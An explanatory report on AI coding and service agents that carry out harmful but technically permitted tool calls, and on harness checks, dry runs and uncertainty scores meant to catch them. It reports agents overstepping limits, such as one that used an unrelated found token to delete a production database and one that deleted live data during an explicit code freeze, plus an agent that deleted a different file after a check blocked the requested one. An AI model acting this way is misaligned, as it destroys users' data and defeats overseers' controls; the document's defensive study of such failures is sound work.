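PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database those companies relied on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

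Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. To do that it needed an access token, and it found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names. The request contained a single instruction:

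```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, accepted the token and deleted the volume. According to Railway's side of the story, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the API carried out deletions immediately, while customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the documentation described deletion through the API as permanent. Railway added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions after the PocketOS incident.

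Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Taken literally, the rule doesn't cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose clearly does. The agent also wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether production used the same volume. Looking up the volume's environment before the call could have revealed the error. The agent's explanation fits the known facts, but the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. Crane's post doesn't include the trajectory, which would show what the agent had looked up.

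Published versions of the case disagree on several points.

- **The token.** Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says tokens limited to one project or environment existed, but PocketOS's token had access to the whole account and Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both accept that this token could delete production data.
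- **The agent's access.** TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the agent "was allowed to operate with production-level access". Crane says it went looking for a token, and Abdelwahab agrees that it found one stored on the user's machine.
- **The companies involved.** Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says Anthropic operates Cursor. Crane treats them as separate companies, with Anthropic supplying the model. The accounts agree that Railway hosted the database.
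- **The loss.** About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was missing everything since. Railway later recovered the database from its own backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both companies confirmed the recovery.

According to both first-hand accounts, the agent used a credential nobody had given it for this task, which is the most important fact for classifying the error.

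### Replit and the code freeze

The instruction was much clearer in a July 2025 incident, when Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, partly from Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a declared freeze on changes. Questioned afterwards, the agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and that it had broken an explicit instruction to wait for human approval.

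The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands, so it was a written rule that no code enforced. As in the PocketOS case, the agent's account of its motives is weak evidence. The empty results may have been a useful warning, but confirming that would require the log.

### Which of these actions were valid but wrong

All of these calls ran, so they passed whatever checks were in place. Strictly speaking, they could all count as valid-but-wrong actions, but some had a simpler remedy than detecting a mistake.

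| Incident | Did the agent have access for the task? | Was there an instruction against it? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow database, July 2026 | Yes | None reported | Wrong target |
| Home folder, December 2025 | To the repository; wider limits not reported | None reported | Wrong scope |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Yes, to delete the mirror | Yes, broken by mistake | Wrong scope |
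| Cryptocurrency transfer | Yes, to close a position | None reported | Wrong amount |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No, it found a token | Yes, though worded for git | Access not given for the task |
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, but under a freeze | Yes, explicit | Instruction ignored |

A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and an enforced freeze would have stopped Replit's agent. These two cases therefore support strict permissions more than they support judging individual actions. The home-folder deletion is a borderline case, because a rule about permitted folders would have caught it. The shadow database incident is the clearest example of a valid but wrong action. The agent needed write access to that database, and the harmful command differed from a safe one only in the address it used.

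None of the accounts describes an automatic check raising the alarm. In the July and September incidents, the agents told the developers that something had gone wrong, but the data was already gone. The September script finished in 103 seconds, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A person alerted when the call started would have had little or no time to react. For actions this fast, a check has to run before the call, or the action has to be reversible.

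The missing checks look easier in hindsight than they were. Comparing the shadow address with the live address is an obvious precaution once the shadow address is known to be wrong, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand, along with similar checks for many other commands. The incident reports also do not show how often such checks would have stopped correct work.

### A deletion that may not have involved an agent

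In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series. The claim came from unnamed sources, who said the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*).

The broadcaster, TV4, denied that AI had deleted the series. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4's investigation found that human error caused the deletion, that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but TV4 had to have the series recut and moved the premiere from November to 2027.

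TV4's finding isn't independent, because it was investigating a loss in its own production. But TV4 is a named organisation, while the competing claim is anonymous, and neither side has published a command or a log. The case shouldn't count as an agent error unless better evidence appears, though a list compiled from the first headlines would probably have included it.

### What a collection of incidents can count

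Cyera's study is a large attempt to gather such cases. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), safety research, the security press and online discussions. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to research the records, remove unsuitable ones and group the rest, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

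Cyera sells AI security products, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Halamish and Tokarev published the study on a website that also advertises those products, including Agent Guardian and AI Runtime Protection. This commercial interest doesn't make the cases false.

The published categories are also hard to match to the headline number. They contain 59 cases of weak or bypassed access controls, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, for a total of 218, and the study doesn't explain how these relate to the 188 or the 344. The damage category includes robotaxis that stranded passengers and trading agents that lost money, so 188 isn't a count of valid-but-wrong tool calls. The cryptocurrency transfer appears under access control, so the financial category isn't a reliable count of wrong amounts either.

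Collections of incident reports can repeat errors from the original reports. A month after the PocketOS incident, Halamish and Tokarev still described some of the data as permanently lost. The summary in the OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is labeled as AI-generated. It says the agent misinterpreted a routine task and omits the token the agent found. Someone using these entries to decide what a detector should check would miss an important part of the case.

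Cyera's collection also lacks a count of the actions that went right. The 188 incidents would mean a failure rate of about one in 5,300 if they came from a million writes, or one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. In the September case, InternetUA reports that the developer's previous ten tasks went without problems. Eleven tasks are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and the developer would probably never have posted about ten successes alone.

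Trends in incident reports are hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They connect the rise with the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. More agents could produce more incidents even if each agent became more reliable, and press attention could make people more likely to report them.

### Why quiet errors are probably missing

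Cyera's damage category contains 65 cases of deleted data or code and 23 of what it calls silent integrity failure, such as invented records or test results that hide broken code. These counts come from public reports, and deletions are easy to notice. A customer who receives a slightly wrong refund may not notice, and a company that finds the mistake can correct it without telling anyone. Halamish and Tokarev think leaks and access problems are heavily under-reported for similar reasons.

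Even a large error can look ordinary in a log. A developer writing as spikelab reports that an automatic step at the end of a Claude Code session saved a version of the project containing only one of its 876 files, so Git recorded the other 875 as deleted. An AI-written note then described the change as "remove archived logs and obsolete project files". The developer points out that the note matched the recorded change, and that someone skimming the project's history would have taken it for routine housekeeping. The loss of three rows from a customer table would have been even harder to notice.

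In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 65% of organisations reported at least one security incident caused by AI agents in the previous year. According to Claw Times, 41% named unintended actions in business processes as a consequence, and 43% named operational disruption. Unintended actions could include wrong payments or altered records, but the category is too broad to show how many of either there were. TechIntelPro reports that Token Security commissioned the survey. The company promotes its own approach to controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

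Respondents can report only the errors their organisations noticed. Estimating how many they missed would require comparing a random sample of an agent's completed writes with the original requests and the records as they were at the time.

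## Checking a call against the request and the records before it runs

A state check is a fixed rule in the harness's code that compares a proposed write with the request and the current records before the call runs. It makes part of the comparison that could be made with the original request after the write finishes, when it would be too late to prevent an error.

### The procedure

The harness intercepts a write call before it reaches the tool. A check then reads the records the call would affect and tests a condition on them. If the condition holds, the harness runs the call unchanged. Otherwise, the harness blocks the call and gives the agent a reason in place of the tool's result, so the agent can correct the call or ask the customer.

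For the customer who wants to cancel Thursday's flight and keep Friday's, a short check could look like this:

```
def check_cancel(call, request, db):
    booking = db.read(call.booking_id)
    if booking is None:
        return reject("No such booking.")
    if request.cancel_date is None:
        return reject("Ask which flight to cancel.")
    if booking.flight_date != request.cancel_date:
        return reject(f"{booking.id} is for {booking.flight_date}, "
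                      f"but the request is for {request.cancel_date}.")
    return allow()
```

The agent's call targets booking PL9C2W. The check looks up that booking and rejects the call because the date is 11 December, not the requested 10 December. A call with RX4T7L passes. The three standard checks could not distinguish between these two calls.

Even the first test in this function, checking that the record exists, would stop some errors. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory analytics agent that invented 43% of the identifiers in 72 tool calls. In one case, the invented identifier matched no rows, and the agent reported that the station had no recorded faults.

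When the check itself crashes, Reddy and colleagues let the call through so that a bug in the check doesn't block correct work. For an irreversible payment, blocking the call may be safer.

### When the date is wrong

The function assumes `request.cancel_date` is correct, but that date has to be extracted from the customer's message, and that step can go wrong. If the customer writes "cancel my flight on Thursday and keep the one on Friday", the correct date is Thursday, 10 December, but a careless parser might take the last day mentioned, Friday.

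| Date extracted from the request | Call to cancel Thursday (right) | Call to cancel Friday (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | allowed | blocked |
| 11 December | blocked | allowed |
| none | agent must ask | agent must ask |

If the date is wrong, the check blocks the right call and approves the wrong one. If the model that chose the booking also extracted the date, a single misreading can make both wrong, and they will still match. A date the customer picks from a calendar avoids this problem. But if she has two flights on Thursday, even the correct date can't identify which booking she means.

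Evidence from coding agents also suggests that extraction is the weak step. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that extracts what a command assumes about a code project, such as that a file exists, and then looks in the project to see whether it is true. In a test on 2,508 actions, a version that flagged every assumption without looking had a precision of 57.9%. Reading the project raised precision to 94.0%, with a recall of 72.2%. The checker missed 390 bad calls, 288 because it never extracted the false assumption and only 13 because of the lookup step.

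Most of those calls would have failed with an error anyway, so the checker mainly saves time. Its results don't show that a similar check would catch the same share of wrong bookings.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied errors closer to the airline's. They gave five models 60 office tasks in which people, documents, events and accounts were easy to mistake for one another. Agents that had to act never chose the wrong tool, but they acted on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs. On calendar tasks where the target depended on a date, they picked the wrong event in 90% to 100% of runs. The way the tasks were written may partly explain this, since five models rarely fail so consistently on a clear request.

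They also tried a rule that allowed a call only if one candidate was a strong match and clearly ahead of the next best. The rule eliminated wrong-record actions but cut the share of completed tasks from 74.0% to 31.7%, because the agent stopped to ask in the other 68.3% of runs. Agents that had to act were wrong in only 26.0% of runs, so roughly six in ten of those stops probably interrupted runs that would have gone well. A prompted model scored the candidates in this experiment, so the rule depended on the model's judgement. The date comparison needs much less computation, but it works only when the request contains a date.

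### Four checks on fifty airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues ran the most thorough test of state checks. Most of their GPT-4o-mini agent's failures produced no tool error. They added four checks that run before the τ²-bench airline tools. Each check could read the proposed call and the database, but it couldn't change anything, call a model or use the benchmark's answers. The last column comes from their audit, which compared blocked calls with the benchmark's solutions.

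| Check | What it blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that fails the fare, timing, insurance or flown-flight rules | 161 of 161 |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 70 of 90 |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for bags or removing them against policy | 2 of 42 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 of 9 |

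They ran all 50 tasks five times with and without the checks. They then repeated the GPT-4o-mini comparison with fifteen new random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices.

| Agent | Success without checks | Success with checks | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% | 250 |
| GPT-4o-mini, new seeds | 30.8% | 43.1% | 750 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 250 |

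The GPT-4o-mini gain is solid for these tasks, and it is concentrated in the 26 tasks where a check fired, as you would expect if the checks caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while on the other 24 it rose by five points, which could be chance. Across all 50 tasks, the share the agent got right on all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

The GPT-5.2 gain is less certain. Nobody has replicated it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Success doubled on the 18 tasks where a check fired, but results got worse on three of them.

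One check accounted for most of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues also tested five checks together, then removed them one at a time. Removing the cancellation check lowered success by two points, while removing any of the others raised it by three to six, even the passenger-count check, which was right every time it fired. A correct block doesn't give the agent an alternative action, and on one task the agent kept retrying a blocked call and failed all five runs.

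The cancellation check was most useful when a customer lied. It relied on the booking record instead of the customer's account. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the checks, and in at most 1 of 16 in each comparison without them.

Part of the gain in this experiment may come from the reason returned with each block, which gives the agent a hint, rather than from the block itself. Nobody tested whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. The rules also came from the policy for the same 50 tasks used to test them, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks.

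Two controls showed no gain. In the retail tasks, whose tools already refuse most forbidden calls, success fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37 with extra checks. On BFCL, where the added check never fired, success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. State checks help when a tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden write.

None of the four airline checks reads the customer's request, so the Friday cancellation would still pass once the agent had read the booking. The results are good evidence for moving policy rules into code, but for a check on the requested date they show only that the mechanism can work.

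### Records that change after the check

A check can read the right record and still approve a wrong write if the record changes before the write happens. Suppose the airline moves PL9C2W from Thursday 10 December to Friday 11 December just after the check reads it. The tool then cancels a Friday flight, although the check approved cancelling a Thursday one.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting jobs and granting access. When they forced a change into the gap between reading and writing, 45.5% of decisions led to an unsafe write with a separate check, no better than with no check. When changes arrived at random times, the rate was at most 0.2%, because the gap was very short. The risk therefore depends on how often the records change and how long the harness waits before writing,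 for example while a person approves the call.

The fix is to put the condition inside the write:

```
UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = 'PL9C2W'
  AND flight_date = '2026-12-10'
  AND status = 'confirmed';
```

The database changes the row only if every condition holds at that moment. If the flight is on 11 December, no row matches and the database changes nothing. In 3,520 scripted decisions, conditional writes like this made no unsafe change that their conditions covered, and they never blocked an action because of a harmless change.

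A simpler method gives each record a version number and blocks the write if the number has changed since the agent read the record. It also prevented every unsafe write in that test, but it blocked 80% of the actions where the change was harmless or unrelated. A new meal preference would block a cancellation just as a new flight date would.

The source of the version number also matters. No unsafe writes got through when the harness stored the number, but 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model had to copy the number into its call. Some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and occasionally it matched the record's new version. If possible, a value used to check the model should come from outside the model.

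The same experiments show why the reason for a block should be specific. After a block that should have ended the attempt, agents retried the unsafe write 48.2% of the time if they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 5.2% of the time when they got the current record and were told only that a condition had failed, and 1.6% of the time when they were also told which condition. These were small models, so larger ones may retry less.

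### Designing calls so that mistakes show

Whether a check can catch a wrong target depends partly on what the call contains. The reference PL9C2W looks equally plausible for either flight, so a check needs information from outside the call to detect a wrong one. Experiments have measured a similar problem in code edits.

A coding agent can specify the text it wants to replace by line number, such as lines 40 to 52, or by quoting it. If somebody adds a line near the top of the file before the edit runs, the line numbers point to the wrong code, but the edit still goes through. If the agent quoted the text instead, either the quote still matches or the edit fails with an error.

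Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared such formats on 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi created the correct result of each edit first, then shifted or re-indented the file before applying the edit, so any other result was known to be wrong.

| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly after the file changed | Applied wrongly without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
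| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest matching text | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The line-number figure is for files that had shifted by one line. Exact matching never changed the wrong place, but it rejected most edits, so the agent would often have to read the file again and retry. Accepting the closest match completed nearly all the edits, but 39.3% of edits that had to change several places went wrong silently. When edits named a function instead of a line, 12.7% changed another function with the same name, even in unchanged files.

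The zero error counts depend on refusing ambiguous matches. When Althoubi let the program use the first of several exact matches, about 2% of edits landed in the wrong place. A stricter version of closest-match editing, which required a strong match that was much better than the second-best, made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But it applied about half of the single edits to changed files, while the looser version applied 98%.

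The same idea could apply to bookings. The airline could require each cancellation to include the flight date as well as the reference:

```
{"name": "cancel_booking",
 "arguments": {"booking_id": "PL9C2W",
               "flight_date": "2026-12-10"}}
```

The harness looks up PL9C2W, finds 11 December and rejects the call. Althoubi did not test this on business records, so the extension is inferred from the edit results. The check should catch an agent that understood the request but picked the wrong reference, but it won't catch one that thinks the customer wants to cancel Friday, because that agent will supply Friday's reference and date.

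The check also fails if the model copies the date from the booking it has already chosen, since the two dates will always match. Asking for the date before showing the agent any bookings might reduce this risk. The extra field must also differ between the likely targets. A customer number would not help here, since both bookings have the same one.

Althoubi ran a second experiment on shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The checker tested whether a command followed the shell's grammar, whether the program existed and whether its help pages listed the options used. It caught 95.8% of 7,944 invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of 1,986 valid ones. All the false alarms came from real options the checker failed to find in the help pages. The grammar and program tests alone caught half the invalid commands with no false alarms.

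Four in five commands in that test were invalid. If only 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, about nine in ten of the checker's alarms would be false. The checker also tests only whether a command can run as written. It would have passed the command that deleted a user's home folder in December 2025, because that command used a real program with real options.

### Previews and dry runs

It can be hard to tell from a command what it will change. A preview, or dry run, works out the changes without making them permanent, so that a check can test them first. For the developer whose script followed links out of a project copy, a dry run would have listed thousands of files in the live project for deletion. A check that every listed file was inside the copy could then have stopped the script, provided the check resolved the links first.

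With a database, the harness can easily preview an update before making it. It starts a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards together, then runs the update, counts the changed rows and discards the result. If a request concerns one customer and the update would change 4,000 rows, the harness can refuse to run it. Counting rows won't reveal that the agent is cancelling the wrong flight, because cancelling the right one would also change a single row. To catch that error, the preview has to include the flight date, and something still has to compare the date with the request.

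Some systems check a whole task rather than a single call. *Cordon* (2026) describes a design that holds back a task's effects until a final commit, so that a check can examine them together. Checking later reveals more of what the agent did, but it works only for effects the system can still withhold. The airline can delay its own database change, but it can't try out a bank transfer and then discard it unless the bank supports that.

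If the real service has no preview, the call can be tested in a simulator instead. *Gecko* gives the agent synthetic tool responses and uses a second model to judge whether each argument fits the task. In its tests, the second model caught only about 60% to 70% of arguments with the wrong meaning. A simulated booking system could also lack the detail that makes a real call wrong, such as a link between two reservations.

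A trial run can reveal effects that a tool's description leaves out. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) used mock runs to look for such effects in 16 tools, half of them deliberately made malicious. Preview commands can also have unexpected effects. The Prisma command that emptied a live database in July 2026 was only supposed to make a comparison. Somebody has to confirm that a dry run writes nothing before relying on it.

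### Letting a model write the rules

Writing checks by hand takes time, and a long policy may need dozens. A model can read the policy and propose checks, but a harness will enforce a proposed check even if it is wrong.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often the proposed rules are bad. A model turns each policy clause into a rule by choosing a condition from a fixed list and the tools it should guard. The system repeats this five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts agree on. Ordinary code then looks for rules that cannot work, and it had to repair or reject 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline (36.7%) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13.2%).

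One retail clause required the customer to be authenticated at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Because the rule also blocked the two tools that authenticate customers, no conversation could have got past it. Other rules relied on arguments that their tools don't have. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the tests on a separate batch of proposals, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

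A rule can also run without errors but enforce the wrong policy. In a telecom policy, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" was turned into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations through the rule, which would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully. Replay is an easy way to test any new check, including a hand-written one, but it requires trusted recordings of past runs.

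These tests missed some less obvious mistakes. A rule based on "basic economy flights cannot be modified" also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison had the same fault, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. Another rule was too weak because it checked only whether the user had asked for some change, while the policy required the user to have requested the calendar event's title and participants.

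With a 26-billion-parameter open model as the agent, the finished rules cut the share of writes that broke a policy clause from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. A separate set of hand-written rules scored the writes, so these figures cover only the clauses in that set. The success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% in airline tasks and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% in retail tasks, but both changes could be due to chance. The system is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't rerun the method.

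Most of the blocks came from a single rule requiring the customer to confirm a write before it happens. Such a rule prevents many unapproved changes, but if it tests only for a "yes", an agent can ask about cancelling Thursday's flight, get a yes and cancel Friday's. To catch that, the check must also compare the call with what the customer agreed to.

*NOMOS* also includes a broad check that lets an agent act only on targets the user named. In a simulated Slack workspace, rules of this kind cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users there ask for things like a summary of "the article Bob posted", and the agent has to find the link itself. The rule treats a target that the agent correctly looked up the same as one it had no reason to touch.

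Matching names and numbers against the user's message can also approve the wrong target. During a security test, a user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the check refused. The agent then deleted file 1, and the check allowed it because the number 1 appeared in a numbered list in the user's message. Similarly, a check that accepts any date in the message would let the agent delete Friday's item when the user had written "keep the one on Friday".

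### Errors that no fixed rule can see

A state check tests only the conditions that somebody wrote down. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their conditions left out, such as deleting a file that another job had just started using. The conditional writes let all five through in every trial. Adding the missing condition helps but isn't always enough. With it in place, the database still deleted a file while the other job was registering its use of that file. The deletion was safe only after both operations had to take turns on the same record.

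Code can't check some requests, such as "cancel the one I booked by mistake", against the records, because no stored field shows which booking was the mistake. A rule can require the agent to ask the customer which booking she means, and code can then check the call against her answer.

The records can also be wrong. If the database lists the wrong departure date, the check will compare the request with that date and may approve the wrong cancellation. If the policy leaves the size of a refund to staff judgement, code can enforce a maximum, but every amount below it will pass.

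State checks also miss omissions, because they run only when the agent proposes a call. If the agent promises a refund but never issues it, the refund check never runs.

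## Asking the model again and measuring its confidence

An agreement check runs the same model several times on the same step and treats differences between the resulting calls as a warning. If the model has low confidence about which booking to cancel, the calls will sometimes name different bookings. Unlike a state check, an agreement check doesn't require anyone to think of a condition beforehand, but it can catch a wrong call only if the model had low confidence in that call.

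### Ten samples of one call

Before a write runs, the harness sends the model the same conversation, tool definitions and records again, say ten times. It doesn't run any of the ten calls it gets back. The model picks each token at random according to its probability, so the calls can differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeating the request reveals almost nothing.

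The harness then parses each call into a tool name and a set of named values, and groups the calls whose parsed forms are equal. These two differ as text but make the same call:

```
cancel_booking(booking_id="PL9C2W", reason="customer_request")
cancel_booking(reason='customer_request', booking_id='PL9C2W')
```

Suppose seven of the ten samples cancel RX4T7L, Thursday's booking, and three cancel PL9C2W, Friday's. Entropy measures the spread. It is zero when all the calls agree and grows as they scatter:

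```
H = -(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3)
  = 0.250 + 0.361
  = 0.611
```

An even split between two different calls would give an entropy of 0.693, and ten different calls would give 2.303. The harness raises an alarm when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. A simpler measure is the share of samples in the largest group, here 70%.

Neither number shows which booking is right. If seven samples had been calls to cancel Friday's flight and three had been calls to cancel Thursday's, the entropy would still be 0.611, and running the most common call would cancel the wrong flight. When the samples split, it is therefore better to ask the customer than to take a vote. A split may also mean that the request was unclear, as when she writes only "please cancel my flight".

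### The probability of a single call

Another method needs less computation because it uses the probabilities the model assigned while writing the original call. The harness adds up the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing, and less likely tokens add more.

Suppose the call has 30 tokens. The model gave the token that begins the booking reference a probability of 0.70 and one other token 0.98, and it was practically certain of the rest. The negative log probabilities add up to 0.357 + 0.020 = 0.377, which corresponds to a probability of about 69% for the whole call.

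Averaging the same numbers over the 30 tokens gives 0.013, as if the model were 99% sure. The average hides the one choice that matters because most of the tokens are brackets, field names and other text the model could hardly get wrong.

The sum requires no extra model calls, but it does require the token probabilities, whereas repeated sampling works with any model. Ye and colleagues point out that providers of the strongest closed models often don't reveal these probabilities.

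### How well the scores separate right calls from wrong ones

Ye and colleagues compared these methods on eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, using single-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. They checked the call each model made at temperature 0 against the reference answer and drew ten more samples at temperature 1. They left out the 3.4% of outputs that Python couldn't parse, because those calls would never run.

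| Score | AUROC on the four tasks combined |
|---|---|
| Summed token score, one call | 0.76 |
| Same, counting only tokens that affect the call's meaning | 0.78 |
| Average token score, one call | 0.71 |
| Entropy over ten samples, grouped by exact text | 0.72 |
| Entropy over ten samples, grouped by parsed form | 0.74 |
| Model's own judgement of whether the call is right | 0.68 |
| Number of tokens in the call | 0.61 |

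The single-call sum did slightly better than entropy, but on tasks with a valid answer the difference could have been due to chance. Entropy did about as well as the sum when Ye and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 or drew 30 samples. The extra samples therefore gave no clear advantage, although generating the ten samples took about three hours across all the models, compared with about 40 minutes for the original calls.

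The parsed form used for grouping is an abstract syntax tree, which ignores the order of named arguments. Grouping by syntax tree improved the median result on nine of ten task sets, though only one gain was statistically significant. Counting only meaningful tokens helped less consistently across models. Majority share did about as well as entropy, so an operator without access to token probabilities can use majority share instead.

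Testing on mixed tasks matters because an operator would normally set one threshold for every request. Suppose that for single cancellations a right call scores 0.1 and a wrong one 0.3, while for requests needing several changes a right call scores 0.6 and a wrong one 0.9. Within each kind of request, the score ranks the wrong call above the right one. When the two kinds are mixed, the wrong cancellation scores lower than the right set of changes, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75, and no single threshold can flag both errors without also flagging a correct call. In the experiment, mixing the tasks did little harm to the summed score, whose AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 on the separate tasks and 0.76 on the mixture.

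The practical benefit is moderate. On the hardest of the four tasks, where a request needs several calls and some of the available tools are irrelevant, the models were right 79% of the time. Withholding the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty raised accuracy on the rest to 86%. For 1,000 requests, that means flagging about 112 of the 210 wrong answers (a recall of 53%) and 188 of the 790 right ones (a false-alarm rate of 24%). Flagging 30% at random would have caught about 63 wrong answers.

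The scores can also flag calls that the model shouldn't have made at all. When Ye and colleagues expanded the simplest task with requests that no available tool could satisfy, the summed score reached 0.81 and entropy reached 0.76.

One of the wrong calls helps explain why resampling added so little. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked for the value of a Rodin sculpture, it added the argument `year=1882`. All the new samples contained the same mistake and differed only in harmless details such as the type of quotation mark. But the model had given the mistaken token slightly less than full probability, which affected the summed score. Tool calls leave little room for variation. Their tokens had an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered general-knowledge questions.

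The tool in that example declares no `year` argument, so a schema check would have rejected the call. The AUROC figures therefore include some errors that simpler checks already catch, and the AUROC for valid-but-wrong calls alone could be higher or lower.

### Training a filter on repeated calls

A classifier can combine several signs of doubt. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) trained one on the calls that three small open models produced when asked the same thing up to five times. If the classifier classifies a group of calls as unreliable, the agent replies "I don't know" instead of making a call.

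Broecker and colleagues score an agent by subtracting its incorrect calls from its correct ones and dividing by the total, with an abstention counting as zero. An agent with 80 correct calls and 20 incorrect ones scores 0.60. A filter that stops 10 wrong calls and 5 right ones raises the score to 0.65, while one that stops 10 wrong calls and 15 right ones lowers it to 0.55. A filter helps only if more than half of the calls it stops are wrong. That is a strict standard for an airline that considers a wrong cancellation much worse than an unnecessary question. Broecker and colleagues note that users can change the penalty.

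The classifier had three levels of access to the model. It could use the text of the calls, the text plus token probabilities, or both plus internal states (the numbers the network computes as it writes). The table gives Llama-3.2-3B's score without a filter and how much each version of the filter changed it.

| Test | Score without filter | Change with text | Change with text and probabilities | Change with text, probabilities and internal states |
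|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python | 0.710 | -0.025 | +0.028 | +0.033 |
| Multiple | 0.700 | +0.025 | +0.050 | +0.060 |
| Parallel | 0.570 | +0.055 | +0.110 | +0.100 |
| APIGen | 0.342 | +0.111 | +0.190 | +0.199 |
| Parallel Multiple | 0.320 | +0.145 | +0.185 | +0.170 |
| Simple JavaScript | 0.280 | +0.080 | +0.120 | +0.100 |
| Irrelevance | 0.025 | +0.017 | +0.192 | +0.204 |
| Simple Java | -0.100 | +0.150 | +0.100 | +0.090 |

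Using text alone improved scores on seven of the eight tests but lowered the score on simple Python calls. Adding token probabilities improved scores further on every test except Java. Adding internal states raised four scores slightly and lowered the other four, so they help little once the probabilities are available. The best Java score, 0.050, is barely above the zero that an agent would get by refusing every request.

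Some of these gains are probably inflated, because the training questions were rewordings of questions from four of the tests (Multiple, Parallel, Parallel Multiple and Simple Python), with the same functions and expected calls. The improvement on APIGen, a separate collection, is better evidence that the filter works on new requests.

The scoring also favours a filter that looks for disagreement. Broecker and colleagues counted a group as correct only if every call was correct. So a group with four right calls and one wrong call counted as an error, even though a harness that ran the majority call would have acted correctly.

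The filter sometimes counted harmless differences as uncertainty, for example when a model wrote the same formula as `3x^2` in one call and `3*x^2` in another. Converting values to a standard form before comparing them would remove some of these false alarms.

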